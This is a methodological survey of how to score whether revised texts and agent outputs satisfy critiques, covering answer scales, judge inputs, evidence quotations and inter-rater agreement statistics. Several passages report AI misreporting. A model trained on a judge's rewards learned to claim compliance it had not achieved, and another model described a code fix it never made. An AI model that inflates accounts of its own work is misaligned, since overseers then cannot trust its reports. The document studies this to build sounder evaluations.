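The rates for content are impressive because the formula is strict and gave an agent no credit for raising a criterion from 0 to 0.5. Allowing half credit could only have raised these rates. Choosing between averaging over critiques and pooling points makes little difference here, since each message contained a single request. An agent with a high rate can still damage other parts of the report, as the losses described earlier show.

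The rates also depend on when the revision is scored. Chen and colleagues ran up to three further rounds of feedback and checked whether each report still satisfied the requests from earlier rounds. For Perplexity's agent, the share of earlier requests still satisfied fell from 90% in the second version to 66% by the fourth, although the agents still satisfied about 90% of each new request. If a critique comes over several rounds, the final version should be scored against all of it.

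### Whether a middle answer makes verdicts less reliable

Several studies report better agreement with yes/no answers than with graded ones. Sharma and colleagues made the most direct comparison, having nine experts and three model judges apply the same criteria to 303 research reports. They measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each possible answer, where 1 means perfect agreement. It ranged from 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible answers and from 0.53 to 0.57 with three. They conclude that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell good reports from bad ones.

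The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A measure averaged over three answers tends to be lower than one averaged over two. If all answers were equally common, random guessing would score about 0.33 with three and 0.50 with two. More importantly, Sharma and colleagues got their two-answer results by counting every "partly" as a "no". Merging two answers removes any disagreement between them and can't create new disagreement. The experiment shows that a researcher can get the agreement of a yes/no scale and still keep a record of partial work by collecting three answers and merging two. It doesn't show that raters become more careful when the middle answer is missing.

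Recording "partly" verdicts can be useful. In the same study, Gemini's agent scored 0.615 when "partly" received no credit and 0.677 when it received half credit. OpenAI's scored 0.597 and 0.664, and Perplexity's 0.487 and 0.566. The order is the same either way, so the middle answer wasn't needed to rank the agents. But the differences imply that very roughly 12% to 16% of the total weight went to criteria that the reports partly satisfied, with the largest share for Perplexity's agent, the weakest of the three. Someone trying to improve that agent would want to know which criteria those were.

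Judges have trouble with the middle of a scale. In *Autorubric* (2026), which tested a model judge on several types of criteria, Gemini 3 Flash tended to avoid the intermediate steps of graded criteria. It chose the right step 44% of the time and came within one step 87% of the time. On factual accuracy, which had no graded scale, it was right 87% of the time. But the graded criteria covered different qualities, which may have been harder to judge. The paper warns against treating yes/no as a universal default on this evidence.

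Li and colleagues cite earlier studies in which people rated computer-generated text more consistently on fine-grained scales than on coarse or yes/no ones. Those raters were judging overall qualities, where a yes/no answer loses a lot of information. A point from a critique is usually narrower, so a yes/no answer loses less. Measured agreement also depends on the statistic used, because weighted kappa penalises a disagreement between "yes" and "no" more than one between "yes" and "partly", while ordinary kappa penalises both equally.

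### Which scale to use

For most critiques, it is best to have raters answer yes, partly or no, with a written definition of "partly", and to report the strict share with the lenient share beside it. If raters can't agree on "partly" after practising on a few examples, they should merge it with "no" and report only the strict share. A yes/no scale is enough when every request is either met or not, or when partial work has no value to the person using the score.

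The two-question method is worth the extra work when the aim is to learn how writers use feedback. A numeric scale should be used only for requests about degree that can't be counted or split, and should run from 0 to 5 with a description of each step. Whatever the scale, the individual verdicts should be published with the score so that readers can apply a different formula.

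## What raters and model judges should see and record

Two raters with the same list of points and the same answer scale can still disagree because they worked from different material. One may have compared the revision with the first draft while the other read only the revision, or one may have seen the writer's claim that everything was fixed. Whoever designs the rating sheet or the model judge's prompt has to decide in advance what material to provide, and nearly every choice prevents one kind of error but risks another.

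### What to show

Raters need the request and the revision, and for many requests they also need the facts behind the text. Someone who reads only the drug-trial summary can see that it gives a length of 18 months, but not whether that is correct. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) measured how much source documents help judges with the related task of finding errors in text written by language models. On one collection of claims, three judges had a balanced accuracy of 0.565 to 0.587 without the documents and 0.775 to 0.795 with them. (Balanced accuracy averages the share of faulty claims a judge flags and the share of sound claims it leaves alone, so guessing scores 0.5.) Every judge with the documents did much better than any judge without them, even though the most expensive judge cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

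Material missing from what the judge sees does more harm when the verdicts go back to the reviser. In another of their experiments, a model revised its answers using reports from a judge that had not seen the instructions. The share of instructions satisfied fell from 84% to 70%, whereas simply telling the model to revise raised it to 87%.

Extra material can also make judges miss errors. When Kumar and colleagues put the right document among ten irrelevant ones, the share of errors that judges found fell by 2 to 5 percentage points. With only the most relevant 11% of the source, judges found 98% as many errors as with all of it. A rater checking the length of the trial therefore needs only the relevant paragraph of the trial report. Raters and judges should see the whole revision, because an excerpt might leave out the one place where "cures" still appears.

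Showing the judge an ideal revision is risky. On news summaries, giving judges the article raised their precision, the share of their complaints that were right, but adding a correct reference summary erased 82% of that gain. A reference did help on questions with a single right answer. Including a single fact in the test is therefore safe, but a complete ideal summary could lead the judge to reject good revisions that merely differ from it.

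Seeing the original draft lets a rater tell "partly" from "no" and notice requests that the draft already met. But it can also make raters too generous, because three sentences look short to someone who has just read five. Raters can reduce this risk by applying the test to the revision before reading the original.

A marked-up comparison helps raters with long texts. When Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked people to choose between two revised answers, the length of the answers made small details hard to track. But a marked-up comparison draws attention to changes, and failures are often in text that stayed the same. In the drug-trial summary, it would show one "cures" crossed out and leave the other unmarked, and it would highlight the empty heading. Raters should therefore see it alongside the full revision.

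### What to hide

Who wrote the revision has no bearing on whether it satisfies a request. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labels attributing a text to the judge itself or to someone else can bias verdicts in either direction. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) lists a preference for recognisable names and a tendency to follow majority opinion among the known biases of model judges. These biases are a reason to hide both the writer's identity and other raters' verdicts.

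Earlier scores can override even what a judge has checked for itself. In a case from *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge confirmed that a program had moved all 200 rows of a database, but still failed the program after reading a false warning from an "expert". The judge scored it 0.70, compared with 0.99 without the warning.

Showing raters the reviser's own summary of changes helps them know where to look, but the summary can be wrong. In one coding task that Yen and colleagues describe, the feedback showed that the tests called a function by a name the code didn't use. Qwen3 Coder Flash correctly identified the mismatch in the explanation accompanying its fourth attempt, but kept the old name in the code. A rater who relied on the explanation would have credited a fix that the model hadn't made.

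Models can learn to claim that they followed instructions. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, trained a model on rewards from a judge that could read only the model's answers. After training, the model explicitly claimed to have complied in 56 of its 541 answers on an instruction-following test, compared with one before. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction fell from 72.1% to 63.4%.

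*When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that an evaluator should grade results recorded in outside systems and ignore the agent's account of its work. For code, this can mean running the tests. For prose, the rater has only the text, which may include the agent's claims about its work. Under Don-Yehiya and colleagues' rule, if a revision announces that the tone is now more formal but the tone hasn't changed, annotators call it a "superficial fix" and answer no.

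Hiding the summary can hide a good reason for ignoring a request, for example that the trial's funder is confidential. It is best to reveal the summary after the verdict, so the rater can note the reason beside a "no" without changing the verdict. Blinding is rarely complete, because a rater may recognise a writer's or a model's style.

### Asking for evidence before the verdict

A rater who has to copy out the words that satisfy a request must first find them, and anyone can check the result. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (Hong, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes RULERS, a scoring system built around this idea. A model turns a human rubric into a checklist that stays the same for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present, and supports its scores with short quotations, each tied to a numbered sentence. The system checks that each quotation appears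 in the sentence cited. Finally, a formula fitted to 200 human-scored texts converts the results to the human scale.

On student essays, RULERS running on GPT-4o-mini reached a weighted kappa of 0.71 with human scores, while the same model reached 0.46 when it gave each essay only an overall score. Hong and colleagues removed the quotations and the checks on them, kept the rest, and found that quotations account for little of that difference.

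| Texts scored | With quotations | Without quotations |
|---|---|---|
| Student essays | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Summaries | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Essays by learners of English | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Sentences generated from data | 0.61 | 0.56 |

Agreement fell on all four tasks, but none of the drops is large compared with its margin of error. The gain in accuracy is probably real but small. Kumar and colleagues found a similarly modest benefit when they numbered the source's sentences and required a citation for each complaint. False complaints about error-free answers fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer.

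The stronger argument for quotations is that other people can check the verdicts. A program can confirm that a quotation is genuine, but not that it supports the verdict. For example, "what placebo-controlled means" is an accurate quotation from the drug-trial summary, but it does not explain the term. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) therefore sorts quotations offered in support of medical claims by whether they support the claim fully, partly or not at all. Two people who sorted 70 of them agreed with a model judge on 91% and 89%, so this extra check seems manageable. It adds one line to the rating sheet, explaining how the quotation addresses the request.

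A quotation can't settle every request. RULERS allows a single sentence for a specific fact, a longer passage for organisation, and several representative passages for tone. When the text contains nothing suitable to quote, the judge lowers its confidence or refers the item to a person. In the drug-trial example, quoting a surviving "cures" proves that the writer didn't remove the word everywhere, but confirming that it is gone requires a search of the whole text.

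Counting is also better left to a program. Liu and Wang describe an instruction to use the letter p at least 15 times. One answer used it 16 times and another 13. A judge that counted with a program chose the right answer in all six trials, while a judge that only read the answers chose the wrong one every time.

The form should accept "none found" in place of a quotation and list the other kinds of evidence that count. If every point requires a quotation, a judge may quote the closest passage and mark the point as addressed even if it wasn't. A judge may also conclude that the tone wasn't softened because no single sentence proves it was.

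The form should ask for the verdict after the reasons. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) warns that a model asked for the score first will then write reasons to justify it. Adding warnings to the prompt is less dependable than changing the order. In *Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (2026), an instruction not to reward long answers lowered a judge's agreement with people from 92% to 89%, because the judge began to treat length as a sign of correctness. Any such warning should be tested on a few revisions with known verdicts.

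### One point at a time or all together

A judge can score all the points of a critique in one call or score each in a separate call. The usual argument for separate calls is the halo effect, in which a judge's impression of one quality influences its verdicts on others. If a writer has added the patient number, shortened the opening and calmed the tone, the judge might be more lenient about the empty heading. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites earlier findings that model judges tend to agree more with people when each point gets a separate call.

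It is unclear how much this choice matters. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found no credible evidence that models show more halo than trained people when both score the same qualities of student essays, but the paper calls the question unresolved because its measure depended so much on the method of analysis. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran three language models both ways on 5,003 text-criterion pairs. Their main conclusions held either way, but these were about how the models compared with cheaper classifiers, so they are only indirect evidence that the choice matters little.

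Separate calls use more text because the judge rereads the same material for each point. In the comparison by Hong and colleagues, a method that scored each quality of an essay separately used about four times as much text as one that gave a single score. Judging points separately can also hide how requests affect each other, such as when a critic wants both a shorter opening and more detail in it. A sensible compromise is to show the judge the whole critique and ask about one marked point. A person who rates many revisions of the same draft can check one point in all of them before starting the next, so they don't have to relearn the test each time.

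Judging the points together with a warning against halo effects takes less work than judging them separately, but the warning could bias the scores. The RULERS prompt forbids identical scores for every quality unless the judge can justify them. Applied to a critique, this rule could push a judge to find fault with a revision that satisfied every request.

### The Seq@K protocol, step by step

Yen and colleagues made most of these choices explicitly in their study of how often models act on feedback. They started with 14 examples they had studied themselves and 11 other tasks. Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet separately labelled 68 revisions from these tasks, and the researchers rewrote the labelling prompt where the two models disagreed. They then fixed the prompt before labelling any revisions that counted toward their results.

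For each revision, the main annotator, Claude Opus 5.5, sees the task, the grading rubric, the earlier attempts with their feedback, the latest failed attempt, the feedback on it, the new attempt and a line-by-line comparison. It doesn't see which model wrote the revision, which run it came from, or any verdicts beyond what the feedback reveals. No batch contains two revisions from the same series of attempts, which keeps the annotator's impression of one from affecting how it judges the next.

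The annotator lists every change the feedback requests and labels each request valid, interpretive, unclear or invalid. A request is invalid if, for example, it comes from a test that contradicts the task. The annotator then records whether the new attempt satisfies each request (yes, partly or no) and quotes the attempt word for word as evidence.

One of the 14 examples shows why the quotation helps. DeepSeek V4 Pro was playing a strength coach for women when a user on a men's netball team asked for a training plan. It correctly refused, but according to the feedback, it had to give the user's gender explicitly as the reason. Each revision reworded the refusal but still gave the netball team as the reason. A marked-up comparison would show many changes, whereas quoting the stated reason shows at once that the requested change wasn't made.

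Under the rule mentioned earlier, a revision gets credit for requests the failed attempt already met. This keeps a mistaken complaint from counting against the reviser, but it also means an exact copy of the failed attempt can get a "yes".

The annotator's labels for the valid requests then place the whole revision in one of three categories. Of 1,035 labelled revisions, Yen and colleagues excluded 62 from faulty coding tasks and 131 whose feedback contained no valid request. The shares given earlier are based on the other 842 and are shown here with the counts and exact categories.

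| Category | Revisions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied no request | 186 | 22% |
| Satisfied at least one request, fully or partly, but not all | 289 | 34% |
| Fully satisfied every request | 367 | 44% |

The middle category is broad. For a critique with ten requests, it includes a revision that partly satisfied one and ignored nine, as well as a revision that fully satisfied nine and partly satisfied the last.

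The annotator never saw the grading verdicts, so they could be used to check its labels. Revisions labeled as satisfying no request almost never passed their next grading, which indirectly supports the labels at the bottom of the scale. The result is weaker evidence for the line between "some" and "all".

The 80% agreement mentioned earlier comes from 165 revisions that Claude Sonnet labelled separately, and it corresponds to a kappa of 0.73. Kappa was only 0.53 on CLBench DKR, a set of tasks that need specialist knowledge. This may be because the feedback on those tasks came as probing questions, so the annotators first had to infer what changes were being requested. A third pass settled 69 disagreements without changing the conclusions.

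Yen and colleagues collected no human labels for these revisions. Both annotators are Claude models, as are three of the models they judged, so their agreement may partly reflect shared mistakes. This risk extends beyond models from one company. On all seven datasets with graded answers that Rao and Callison-Burch used, the judges agreed more with one another than with people. All 2,029 quotations occur word for word in the revisions, so the annotator didn't invent them, but it may still have misread them.

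Anyone using the protocol on ordinary critiques should probably leave out the grading rubric, because it can lead the annotator to judge whether the answer is good instead of whether it did what the critique asked. They should also have people label a sample.

### Human raters

Human raters sometimes lack the knowledge to judge an answer. Don-Yehiya and colleagues employed two annotators, one with long experience and one who specialised in code and mathematics. They still marked 16 of 110 answers with planted faults as "unfamiliar", and 2 of 65 answers that real users had complained about. The kappas reported earlier exclude these answers. An "unfamiliar" option is much better than a guess, but the report should state how often raters used it, since the remaining items are probably easier.

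When the same annotators checked the planted faults, they were allowed to look up claims they didn't know. They could also use a language model to find a source, but not to decide whether the claim was right. That rule would also suit scoring revisions, because a rater who asks a model for the answer is no longer an independent check on a model judge.

Their guidelines for revisions required a strict yes or no. A revision counted as a "no" if it did only one of two requested things, or if it fixed the problem but severely damaged something else. The annotators reported that they could not rule out new faults because the subjects were so varied and the details so fine, so some of their "yes" verdicts depended on a condition they could not confirm. This is another reason to leave new faults out of the verdict and record them on a separate line, where "none noticed" is an acceptable answer.

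The model judge in the same study was given different instructions from the annotators. It gave a score from 1 to 5, with 3 for a partial fix, and then answered true or false. The instructions did not specify which answer a partial fix should get, so the judge's verdicts are not strictly comparable with the annotators'.

Experts can disagree even when they share a fixed rubric. In *RECITE* (2026), ten experts used one to rate revised rules on who may join a clinical trial, and the weighted kappa between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.82. Practice can expose disagreements caused by unclear instructions. Raters can score about a dozen revisions separately, compare their answers and rewrite the instructions where their answers differed, much as Yen and colleagues did with two models. The practice revisions shouldn't count toward the results, because the raters have already discussed them.

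During the real scoring, raters should work alone, and the researcher should keep their first verdicts even after a discussion or a third rater has settled the differences, because agreement can't be calculated from verdicts that people reached together. When verdicts differ, it also helps to check whether the test itself is wrong. In the speech study, one reference answer named only one of the two properties mentioned in a recording, so every answer that gave both was marked wrong. The researchers found this error only because they read the disagreements by hand.

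Long sessions make raters careless. The annotators for *Judge's Verdict* (2025) had training, task quotas, regular breaks and continuous feedback. For revisions, it also helps to shuffle the order, so that raters aren't always tired when they reach the same writer's work, and to repeat a few items late in the session. If a rater's verdicts on the repeated items have changed, the session should end.

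### A rating form for one point

The form below covers the third point of the first drug-trial critique. The rater also receives the full critique, both versions of the summary and a marked-up comparison of the two, but does not see names, earlier scores or a summary of changes.

| Line on the form | Rater's entry |
|---|---|
| Critic's words (filled in beforehand) | Explain "placebo-controlled" |
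| Test (filled in beforehand) | Says that some patients received a dummy treatment so that researchers could compare the drug with it |
| Closest passage in the revision, word for word, or "none found" | "What placebo-controlled means" |
| What the passage does for the request | It is a heading that repeats the term, with no explanation under it |
| Did the original already pass the test? | No |
| Verdict: yes, partly or no | No |
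| Sure, unsure or unfamiliar with the subject? | Sure |
| New faults noticed (not part of the verdict) | The heading has no text under it |

A model judge can fill in the same lines in the same order. For a request to remove or count something, the third line should hold the result of a search or count.

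## Measuring agreement between human raters

If two people independently fill in the rating form for the same revisions, the researcher can compare their verdicts point by point to see how much the adherence score depends on who did the rating. Agreement doesn't show that the verdicts are right, since both raters may make the same mistake. Menzner and Leidner (2026), in *Multi-Label Agreement*, treat agreement as a way to find unclear guidelines and systematic differences between raters, and warn that it doesn't prove the labels valid.

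### Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa

Percentage agreement is the share of points on which two raters gave the same verdict. It is easy to understand, but some agreement would occur even if neither rater read the revision. Two raters who each say "yes" to a random 90% of points will, on average, both say "yes" on 81% of them and both say "no" on 1%, so they will agree on 82%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It applies when the same two raters each give every point one verdict:

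kappa = (*Po* − *Pe*) / (1 − *Pe*)

Here *Po* is the observed agreement, and *Pe* is the agreement we would expect if the raters worked independently but kept their own shares of "yes" and "no". *Pe* equals the product of the two raters' shares of "yes" plus the product of their shares of "no". Kappa is negative when the raters agree less often than expected.

Suppose two raters judge 200 points in each of two studies. The writers addressed nearly all the points in the first study and about half in the second.

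| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 170 | 90 |
| Both say no | 10 | 90 |
| Only the first rater says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Only the second rater says yes | 10 | 10 |
| Observed agreement | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Expected agreement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.80 |

In the first study each rater says "yes" to 180 of the 200 points, so *Pe* is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.82, and kappa is 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. In the second, *Pe* is 0.50 and kappa is 0.40 / 0.50 = 0.80. The raters disagree on 20 points in both studies. Kappa is lower in the first only because nearly all the verdicts are "yes", which raises the agreement expected by chance.

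In studies of revisions, one answer is often much more common than the other. The research agents described earlier, for instance, incorporated over 90% of the requests they received. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* warns that kappa tends to mislead once one answer makes up more than 60% of the total. That threshold seems too cautious. With agreement fixed at 0.90, kappa is still 0.79 when both raters say "yes" to 60% of points and 0.69 at 80%, so most of the drop comes above 80%.

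Kappa is uninformative when a rater gives every item the same answer. If only one of the two raters does this, kappa is always 0, however often they agree. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for an attribute on which two raters agreed for 13 of 14 models. It also reports 0.00 for an attribute on which they agreed for all 14. But if both raters give every item the same answer, *Pe* is 1 and the formula divides zero by zero, so it would be more accurate to call kappa undefined.

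### The dispute over kappa and AC1

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, attributes these low values to the way kappa estimates chance agreement. He argues that raters agree by chance only when at least one is guessing, and that they guess on only some items, whereas *Pe* treats every verdict as a guess. His coefficient, AC1, keeps the form of kappa but replaces *Pe* with 2*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the average of the two raters' shares of "yes". In the first study this is 2 × 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.18, and AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88, twice the kappa. In the second study AC1 is 0.80, the same as kappa.

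Gwet can't observe how often raters guess, so he infers it from their verdicts. His model treats a guess as a coin toss, so he takes an even mix of "yes" and "no" as a sign of frequent guessing and a lopsided mix as a sign of little. This assumption is doubtful for revisions. Verdicts may be evenly mixed because the writers addressed half of the points, and a bored rater who ticks "yes" for every point is guessing but produces a lopsided mix.

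Vach and Gerke (2023), in *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa*, point out that 2*p*(1 − *p*) is the *disagreement* we would expect between two independent raters with the same share of "yes" verdicts. For a given level of agreement, AC1 therefore rises as the verdicts become more lopsided. Two raters who say "yes" to 90% of points at random get a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.78. In one of the paper's examples, both raters say "yes" 90% of the time but never say "no" to the same item. With 200 points, they would both say "yes" to 160 and disagree on the other 40. This is the lowest agreement possible when each rater says "yes" 90% of the time, yet AC1 is 0.76, while kappa is −0.11.

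One of Gwet's own examples has a similar problem. Two raters classified 125 people, agreeing that 118 had a certain trait and disagreeing about the other seven. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa, is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what intuition suggests. AC1 would be 0.94. But the raters gave seven negative verdicts between them and agreed on none of them, so the value near zero is the better description for anyone who needs to find the people without the trait.

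Defenders of kappa reply that raters are bound to look unreliable when the items hardly differ, an argument that *Measuring agreement among several raters* (2023) quotes from Kraemer and colleagues. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen's κ* (de Vet, Mokkink and colleagues, 2013) explains it with weighing scales. An error of half a kilogram matters little when weighing adults, but it makes the scales useless for newborn babies, whose weights differ by only a few kilograms. Kappa likewise measures how well raters can tell the items in a particular set apart. De Vet and colleagues conclude that it is the wrong measure for a doctor who wants to know whether a colleague would make the same diagnosis.

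Both 0.44 and 0.88 are calculated correctly, but they compare the same 0.90 with different baselines. For scoring revisions, 0.44 is more useful, because the main reason to score each point is usually to find the requests the writer didn't meet, and these raters agree poorly on those points. But 0.44 doesn't mean the raters were careless, since raters who disagree just as often get 0.80 on a balanced set.

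Menzner and Leidner advise choosing the main coefficient before seeing the results, which prevents a researcher from picking the most flattering one. Researchers also should not describe AC1 with the labels that Landis and Koch proposed for kappa, such as "moderate" and "substantial". In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, which Gwet co-wrote, switching from kappa to AC1 moves one pair of raters from "moderate" (0.565) to "substantial" (0.757).

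### Reporting the full table

The dispute matters much less if the researcher publishes the four counts. From these, readers can calculate any coefficient they like. They can also calculate agreement on "yes" and on "no" separately, which is what de Vet and colleagues recommend. If both raters say "yes" on *a* points and "no" on *d*, and they split on *b* and *c*:

agreement on yes = 2*a* / (2*a* + *b* + *c*)

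agreement on no = 2*d* / (2*d* + *b* + *c*)

In the first study, agreement on "yes" is 340 / 360 = 0.94 and agreement on "no" is 20 / 40 = 0.50, so when one rater says that the writer didn't address a point, the other agrees only half the time. In the second study, both figures are 0.90.

The counts also show whether one rater is more lenient. If all 20 disagreements in the first study were cases where only the first rater said "yes", kappa would rise only from 0.44 to 0.46. But the table would show a consistent difference, which the raters could probably remove by agreeing on a rule.

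Separate figures for "yes" and "no" also show whether easy points have inflated the overall agreement. Suppose the first study had 200 more points that every revision obviously satisfies, such as "still names the drug". Percentage agreement would rise from 0.90 to 0.95 and AC1 from 0.88 to 0.94. Kappa would rise slightly, to 0.47, and agreement on "no" would stay at 0.50. Menzner and Leidner found a similar effect when three annotators looked for 31 kinds of bias in four news sentences. AC1 was 0.90 with all 31 kinds and 0.65 without the 20 that nobody had used, while a version of kappa was 0.23 both times.

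### Weighted kappa for ordered verdicts

Weighted kappa takes account of the order of yes, partly and no by giving each disagreement a cost:

weighted kappa = 1 − (observed average cost / expected average cost)

With linear weights, the penalty for a disagreement is the number of steps between the two verdicts, so it is 1 for "yes" against "partly" and 2 for "yes" against "no". Quadratic weights square that number, so the penalties for the same two disagreements are 1 and 4.

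Suppose two raters judge 100 points and each gives 50 "yes", 25 "partly" and 25 "no" verdicts. They disagree on 30 points. In one case, all 30 disagreements are between neighbouring verdicts, and in the other, all 30 are between "yes" and "no".

| | Neighbouring verdicts | "Yes" against "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | 70% | 70% |
| Ordinary kappa | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Kappa with linear weights | 0.66 | 0.31 |
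| Kappa with quadratic weights | 0.78 | 0.13 |

When weighted kappa is much higher than ordinary kappa, the disagreements were mostly small. *Balancing Usefulness and Naturalness* (Ben Sghaier, Weyssow and Sahraoui, 2026) reports such a gap for 100 code review comments written by programmers. Two of the researchers agreed on scores from 1 to 10 for each comment and compared them with a model judge's scores. Quadratic weights raised kappa from 0.64 to 0.97 for clarity and from 0.76 to 0.97 for conciseness.

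On a ten-point scale, quadratic weights make the largest possible difference count 81 times as much as a difference of one point, so small differences hardly count. The rise therefore shows that most of the differences were small. It doesn't show that the model matched the researchers' scores more often than the 0.64 implies, because the scores didn't change. It also doesn't show whether two people would agree, since the researchers had settled their own differences before the comparison.

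But a small difference can still matter. Ben Sghaier and colleagues later rewrote comments that scored below 7 for clarity, so a score of 6 instead of 7 could cause a comment to be rewritten. The strict share of a critique also depends on a single line, the one between "yes" and "partly", and quadratic weights treat a disagreement there as minor. Anyone who reports the strict share should therefore also report ordinary kappa for "yes" against everything else.

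Weighting doesn't always raise kappa, and weighted kappa can still be low despite high agreement when most verdicts are the same. In *From Judgments to Issues* (2026), two annotators rating the form of summaries gave the same rating 78.6% of the time and never differed by more than one point. Kappa was still −0.11 with both linear and quadratic weights because one rating accounted for most of the answers.

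### More than two raters

Fleiss' kappa is suitable when three or more raters judge each point and every point gets the same number of verdicts. It measures agreement by pairs. If three of four raters say "yes" and one says "no", three of the six pairs agree, so agreement on that point is 0.50. The average over all points replaces *Po*, and *Pe* comes from all raters' pooled verdicts. Because of this pooling, different points can have different raters, but the coefficient doesn't show whether one rater is unusually strict. *ArgRewrite V.2* (2022) used Fleiss' kappa for several annotators who labelled the purpose of changes to essays. The annotators agreed more when choosing between two broad purposes than among nine narrow ones.

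Fleiss' kappa ignores the order of the verdicts, and its usual formula requires a complete set. Krippendorff's alpha can account for order and handle missing verdicts. It is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. It works for any number of raters, and the researcher decides how far apart two verdicts are. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026), a comparison of human and model revision, needed alpha because missing or invalid submissions reduced the average number of annotators per item from the planned five to between four and five. For complete yes/no verdicts on many points, alpha and Fleiss' kappa are almost identical.

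Researchers must record a missing verdict as missing. Entering a rater's "unfamiliar" as a "no" makes it look as if the rater judged a point that they declined to judge.

### Points from one critique are not independent

Two hundred points from 20 critiques, ten from each, provide less information about rater agreement than 200 points from 200 critiques. A rater who misunderstands the subject of a critique will probably misjudge several of its points, and a badly organised revision makes every point harder to check. A confidence interval that treats the points from the 20 critiques as independent will therefore be too narrow.

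A standard formula estimates how much information is lost when results within a critique are correlated. If each critique has *m* points and the correlation is *r*, *n* points are worth about *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*) independent ones. With ten points per critique and a correlation of 0.2, 200 points are worth about 71. For an agreement of 0.90, the 95% interval then widens from roughly 0.86–0.94 to 0.83–0.97.

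Treating related items as independent can change a study's conclusion. In *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) compared how long lines of code written by Devin, an autonomous coding agent, and by people last before someone changes them. They ran the comparison across projects in 22 ways. When they treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses found that Devin's code was changed sooner. When they accounted for lines in the same project tending to change together, only three did, no more than they got after shuffling the labels.

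The simplest remedy is to resample whole critiques, a form of what statisticians call the bootstrap:

1. From the 20 critiques, draw 20 at random, putting each one back before the next draw. Some critiques will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. For every critique drawn, keep all its points and all the raters' verdicts on them.
3. Calculate kappa, or any other measure of agreement, for this new set.
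4. Repeat the first three steps a few thousand times.
5. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If several writers revised the same draft in response to the same critique, those revisions should be drawn together. Yen and colleagues, for example, drew whole tasks 4,000 times. Even with this method, 20 critiques give little basis for an interval, and five give almost none. The interval also leaves out uncertainty from the choice of raters. Two other people might agree much less, and the only way to find out is to recruit more raters.

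### Slips, unclear rules and real ambiguity

A coefficient shows how much raters disagree but not why. One rater may have overlooked the second "cures" in the drug-trial summary, which more care would prevent. Another may have counted the three-sentence opening as a "no" because the instructions didn't define "partly", in which case the raters need a better rule. Even careful raters may disagree about a request such as "less promotional" because the critique itself is vague.

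To find out why two raters disagree, the researcher can return each disputed point of the critique to both of them, with the passages they quoted but not who quoted which. A rater who overlooked something will usually correct the verdict at once. If the raters agree about the text but apply the answer scale differently, the instructions need work. If they agree about both and still give different verdicts, the point probably has more than one reasonable reading.

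In *CUA-SWE* (2026), a study of coding agents that also use graphical interfaces, two reviewers labelled the same 32 records of agents at work. They differed on 110 entries, and re-examining these changed 17 of the main reviewer's labels. Many of the disagreements about the stages of an agent's work were over whether to write "not observed" or "unknown", which suggests that the rule for choosing between them was unclear. The 17 changes don't measure the total number of mistakes, because the second reviewer may have been wrong in other cases.

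Better instructions can greatly improve agreement. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators marked the passages that a feedback comment should refer to. They chose exactly the same passage 18% of the time in the first batch and 52% in the second, after a major rewrite of that part of the guidelines. Practice alone probably doesn't explain the increase, since agreement on the type of error rose only from 63% to 69% between the same two batches.

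Rewriting the instructions can't settle what the critic meant by "less promotional", so it is better to keep the raters' different verdicts. With five raters, "three said yes and two said partly" is more informative than a majority "yes". Labelling ambiguous points before anyone sees the revision, as recommended earlier, also helps prevent an inflated agreement figure. If raters can call a point ambiguous after disagreeing about it, removing those points will raise agreement even if the raters were careless.

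### Published figures for human agreement

*Using Large Language Models to Assess Young Students' Writing Revisions* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most direct figures. It covers 600 pairs of drafts by American fifth and sixth graders who had received automated feedback on their use of evidence. Raters scored each revision from 0 (no attempt to follow the feedback) to 3 (a substantive improvement in the use of evidence). Two raters agreed on 82% of the 60 pairs they both scored, with a quadratic weighted kappa of 0.74. One of them and a third rater agreed on 83% of another 30 pairs, with a weighted kappa of 0.75.

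These are good results for a four-step scale, but the weighted kappa is lower than one might expect. If the scores for the 60 pairs were spread like those for all 600, and every disagreement had been by a single step, weighted kappa would have been about 0.89. So some of the roughly 11 disagreements were probably by two steps or more. The raters also judged each revision as a whole, so the figures don't measure how well people agree about single points. Each new rater learned the scale from an earlier one, which may produce more agreement than the written instructions would.

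The closest agreement figures for code review and document revision come from tasks in which people classified comments or edits rather than judging whether a revision met a request.

| Task | First round | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Code review comments, one labelling task | 89%, kappa 0.66 | 94%, kappa 0.82 |
| Code review comments, another task | 83%, kappa 0.67 | 93%, kappa 0.86 |
| Edits in revised documents | alpha 0.40 | alpha 0.78 |

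The first two rows come from *Leveraging Reviewer Experience in Code Review Comment Generation* (2024) and the third from *Re3* (2024). In the first round, the two code review tasks had almost the same kappa but differed by six points in percentage agreement, which can happen when the answers to one task are more concentrated in one category. All three figures rose after the researchers discussed disagreements or refined the process, so first-round figures are weak evidence of how well trained raters can agree.
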